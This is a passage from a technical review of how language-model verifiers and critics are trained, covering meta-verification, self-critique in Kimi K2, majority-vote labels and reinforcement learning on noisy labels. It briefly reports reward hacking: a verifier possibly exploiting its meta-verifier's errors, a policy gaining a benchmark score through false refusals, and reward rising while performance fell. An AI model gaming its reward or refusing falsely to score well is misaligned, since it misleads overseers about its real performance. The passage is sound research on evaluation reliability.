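At first, people labelled the new proofs with help from several of the verifier's analyses. Shao and colleagues then automated this step. The verifier analyses each proof n times. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem m times, and a majority vote decides whether that analysis is valid. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no analysis finds a real problem, the label is 1. Shao and colleagues send all other proofs to experts or discard them.

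Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that the verifier detects only some of the time. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in nine out of ten invalid proofs, and no chance in the tenth. A single analysis misses 82% of the flaws, 16 analyses together miss 12.5%, and 64 miss 10%. More analyses hardly help, because the verifier never detects the remaining flaws. Proofs with those flaws get a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept them.

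In the last two cycles, automatic labels replaced human ones completely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures. They report that the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. Because the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, part of that rise may come from the verifier exploiting the meta-verifier's errors.

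The best evidence that the verifier kept up with the policy comes from the final model. For each hard problem, it wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks.

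The verifier was therefore still useful for selecting proofs after the policy had become very strong. But the paper doesn't report how often experts rejected a proof that had passed every check, how accurate the verifier was after each cycle, or how well a frozen verifier would have performed. Some other results, including a comparison on 91 school-competition problems, rely on the final verifier's own scores.

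Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar reward in their experiments with revised solutions and found little effect. They did not have DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so the small effect may be due more to the substitute than to the method.

### Transfer from checkable tasks

A verifier might also improve on open-ended tasks by practising on tasks that have answers. Kimi, the team behind Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2 (2025), gives writing a research report as an example of a task that developers usually regard as uncheckable. For such tasks, the model acts as its own critic:

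1. Supervised fine-tuning on preference data gives the critic its initial ability to judge.
2. The policy writes several responses to an open-ended request.
3. The critic compares them in pairs using written criteria, and the policy trains on the results.
4. Meanwhile, the policy also works on tasks with checkable answers. The outcomes continually update the critic, which then judges the next open-ended responses.

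The critic therefore gets fresh policy outputs with reliable labels, but from other tasks. This may help the critic catch errors that occur in both kinds of task, such as faulty logic or arithmetic. It is less clear how solving maths problems would teach a critic whether advice suits the person who asked for it.

The written criteria cover the rest. Some are general, such as clarity and relevance, and people write others for particular requests. Two are meant to block easy tricks. A response must not open with praise for the user, and it must not explain why it is a good response.

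Such criteria can introduce systematic errors. K2's developers acknowledge that theirs may favour confident answers where caution would be better, because they discourage qualifications such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear answer. A critic that applied these criteria more accurately would show any such bias more consistently.

The published results measure the finished model, not the critic's accuracy as the policy changed. K2 won 85.0% of creative-writing comparisons on a benchmark judged by a language model. This is weak evidence, because Liu, Yu and colleagues' policy used false refusals to score even higher on a similar test. K2's fifth place in a public arena, after more than 3,000 blind user votes, is more independent evidence. Neither result separates the critic's contribution from that of the rest of the training.

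### Agreement among samples

Label-free joint training uses the policy's most common answer as the label. This assumes that correct answers agree with one another more than wrong ones do. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training on majority answers eventually made the reward jump while performance fell. Rewarding the model's confidence in its own answers led to a collapse.

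Proofs and reports are hard to label by comparing them with each other, because two good ones may have hardly a sentence in common. Developers can instead collect several verdicts on the same output. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 98% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models are worth only about two independent judges. Two independent judges with 80% accuracy are together right 80% of the time if ties are broken at random, which is no better than one judge.

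### Does reinforcement learning copy fewer of the labeller's mistakes?

No published experiment appears to train the same verifier with both methods on the same faulty labels, but the two objectives make different predictions. Take one kind of flawed proof, and suppose the labels wrongly approve a share e of such proofs. If the verifier accepts them with probability q, its average reward is

q · e + (1 − q) · (1 − e) = (1 − e) + q · (2e − 1)

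When e is 0.4, the reward is highest at q = 0, so reinforcement learning teaches the verifier to reject all these proofs. When e is 0.6, it teaches the verifier to accept them all. The supervised cross-entropy loss is lowest at q = e, so a supervised verifier would accept them with a probability of 0.4 or 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore removes mistakes the labeller makes less than half the time, but teaches the verifier to always make the mistakes the labeller makes more than half the time. Rounding the supervised verifier's probability to 0 or 1 would do the same.

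A supervised score can also keep information that is lost when a verifier is rewarded for its verdicts. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of invalid proofs and 96% of valid ones. Suppose a developer used its verdicts as labels and its errors were random within each group. Most labels in both groups would be "valid", so a verifier rewarded for matching them would get the highest reward by accepting every proof. A supervised verifier could learn to score invalid proofs 0.62 and valid ones 0.96, which would still rank the valid proofs higher.

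Reinforcement learning offers some protection against isolated wrong labels. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer in the key can mislead a policy only if the policy sometimes produces that answer. A verifier has only two possible verdicts, so it will produce the wrong one more easily. But if it gives the right verdict 99% of the time, four sampled judgements will usually all be right. A wrong label then gives all four the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from it. Supervised training on that label would make a large correction in the wrong direction. For the same reason, GRPO can't correct a blind spot that the verifier already has.

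When a verifier writes out an argument for its verdict, supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy the labeller's faulty arguments as well as the labeller's verdicts, while reinforcement learning that rewards the verdict passes on only the verdicts. But when a label is wrong, the verifier can earn the reward only by writing an argument that ends in the wrong verdict, and training then reinforces that argument.

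Experiments on policies give little reason to expect reinforcement learning to withstand systematic errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong ones. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. With 50% replaced, however, Qwen models got worse on graph problems and Llama models got worse in maths and science. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five improved algorithms on data with wrong labels, and none did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO.

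Developers can correct for random errors if they know the error rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adjust for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. With r for the observed reward, ρ₀ for the rate of wrong acceptances and ρ₁ for the rate of wrong rejections, an unbiased reward is

(r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

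If ρ₀ is 0.2 and ρ₁ is 0.1, an accepted output gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29, so the average reward is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. Because the correction uses the same rates for every output, it cannot identify which proofs a labeller systematically misjudges. Estimating the rates for proofs would also require trustworthy labels.

The closest evidence from verifiers comes from an experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues. A judge trained with both methods had the same weakness for false refusals as the larger model.
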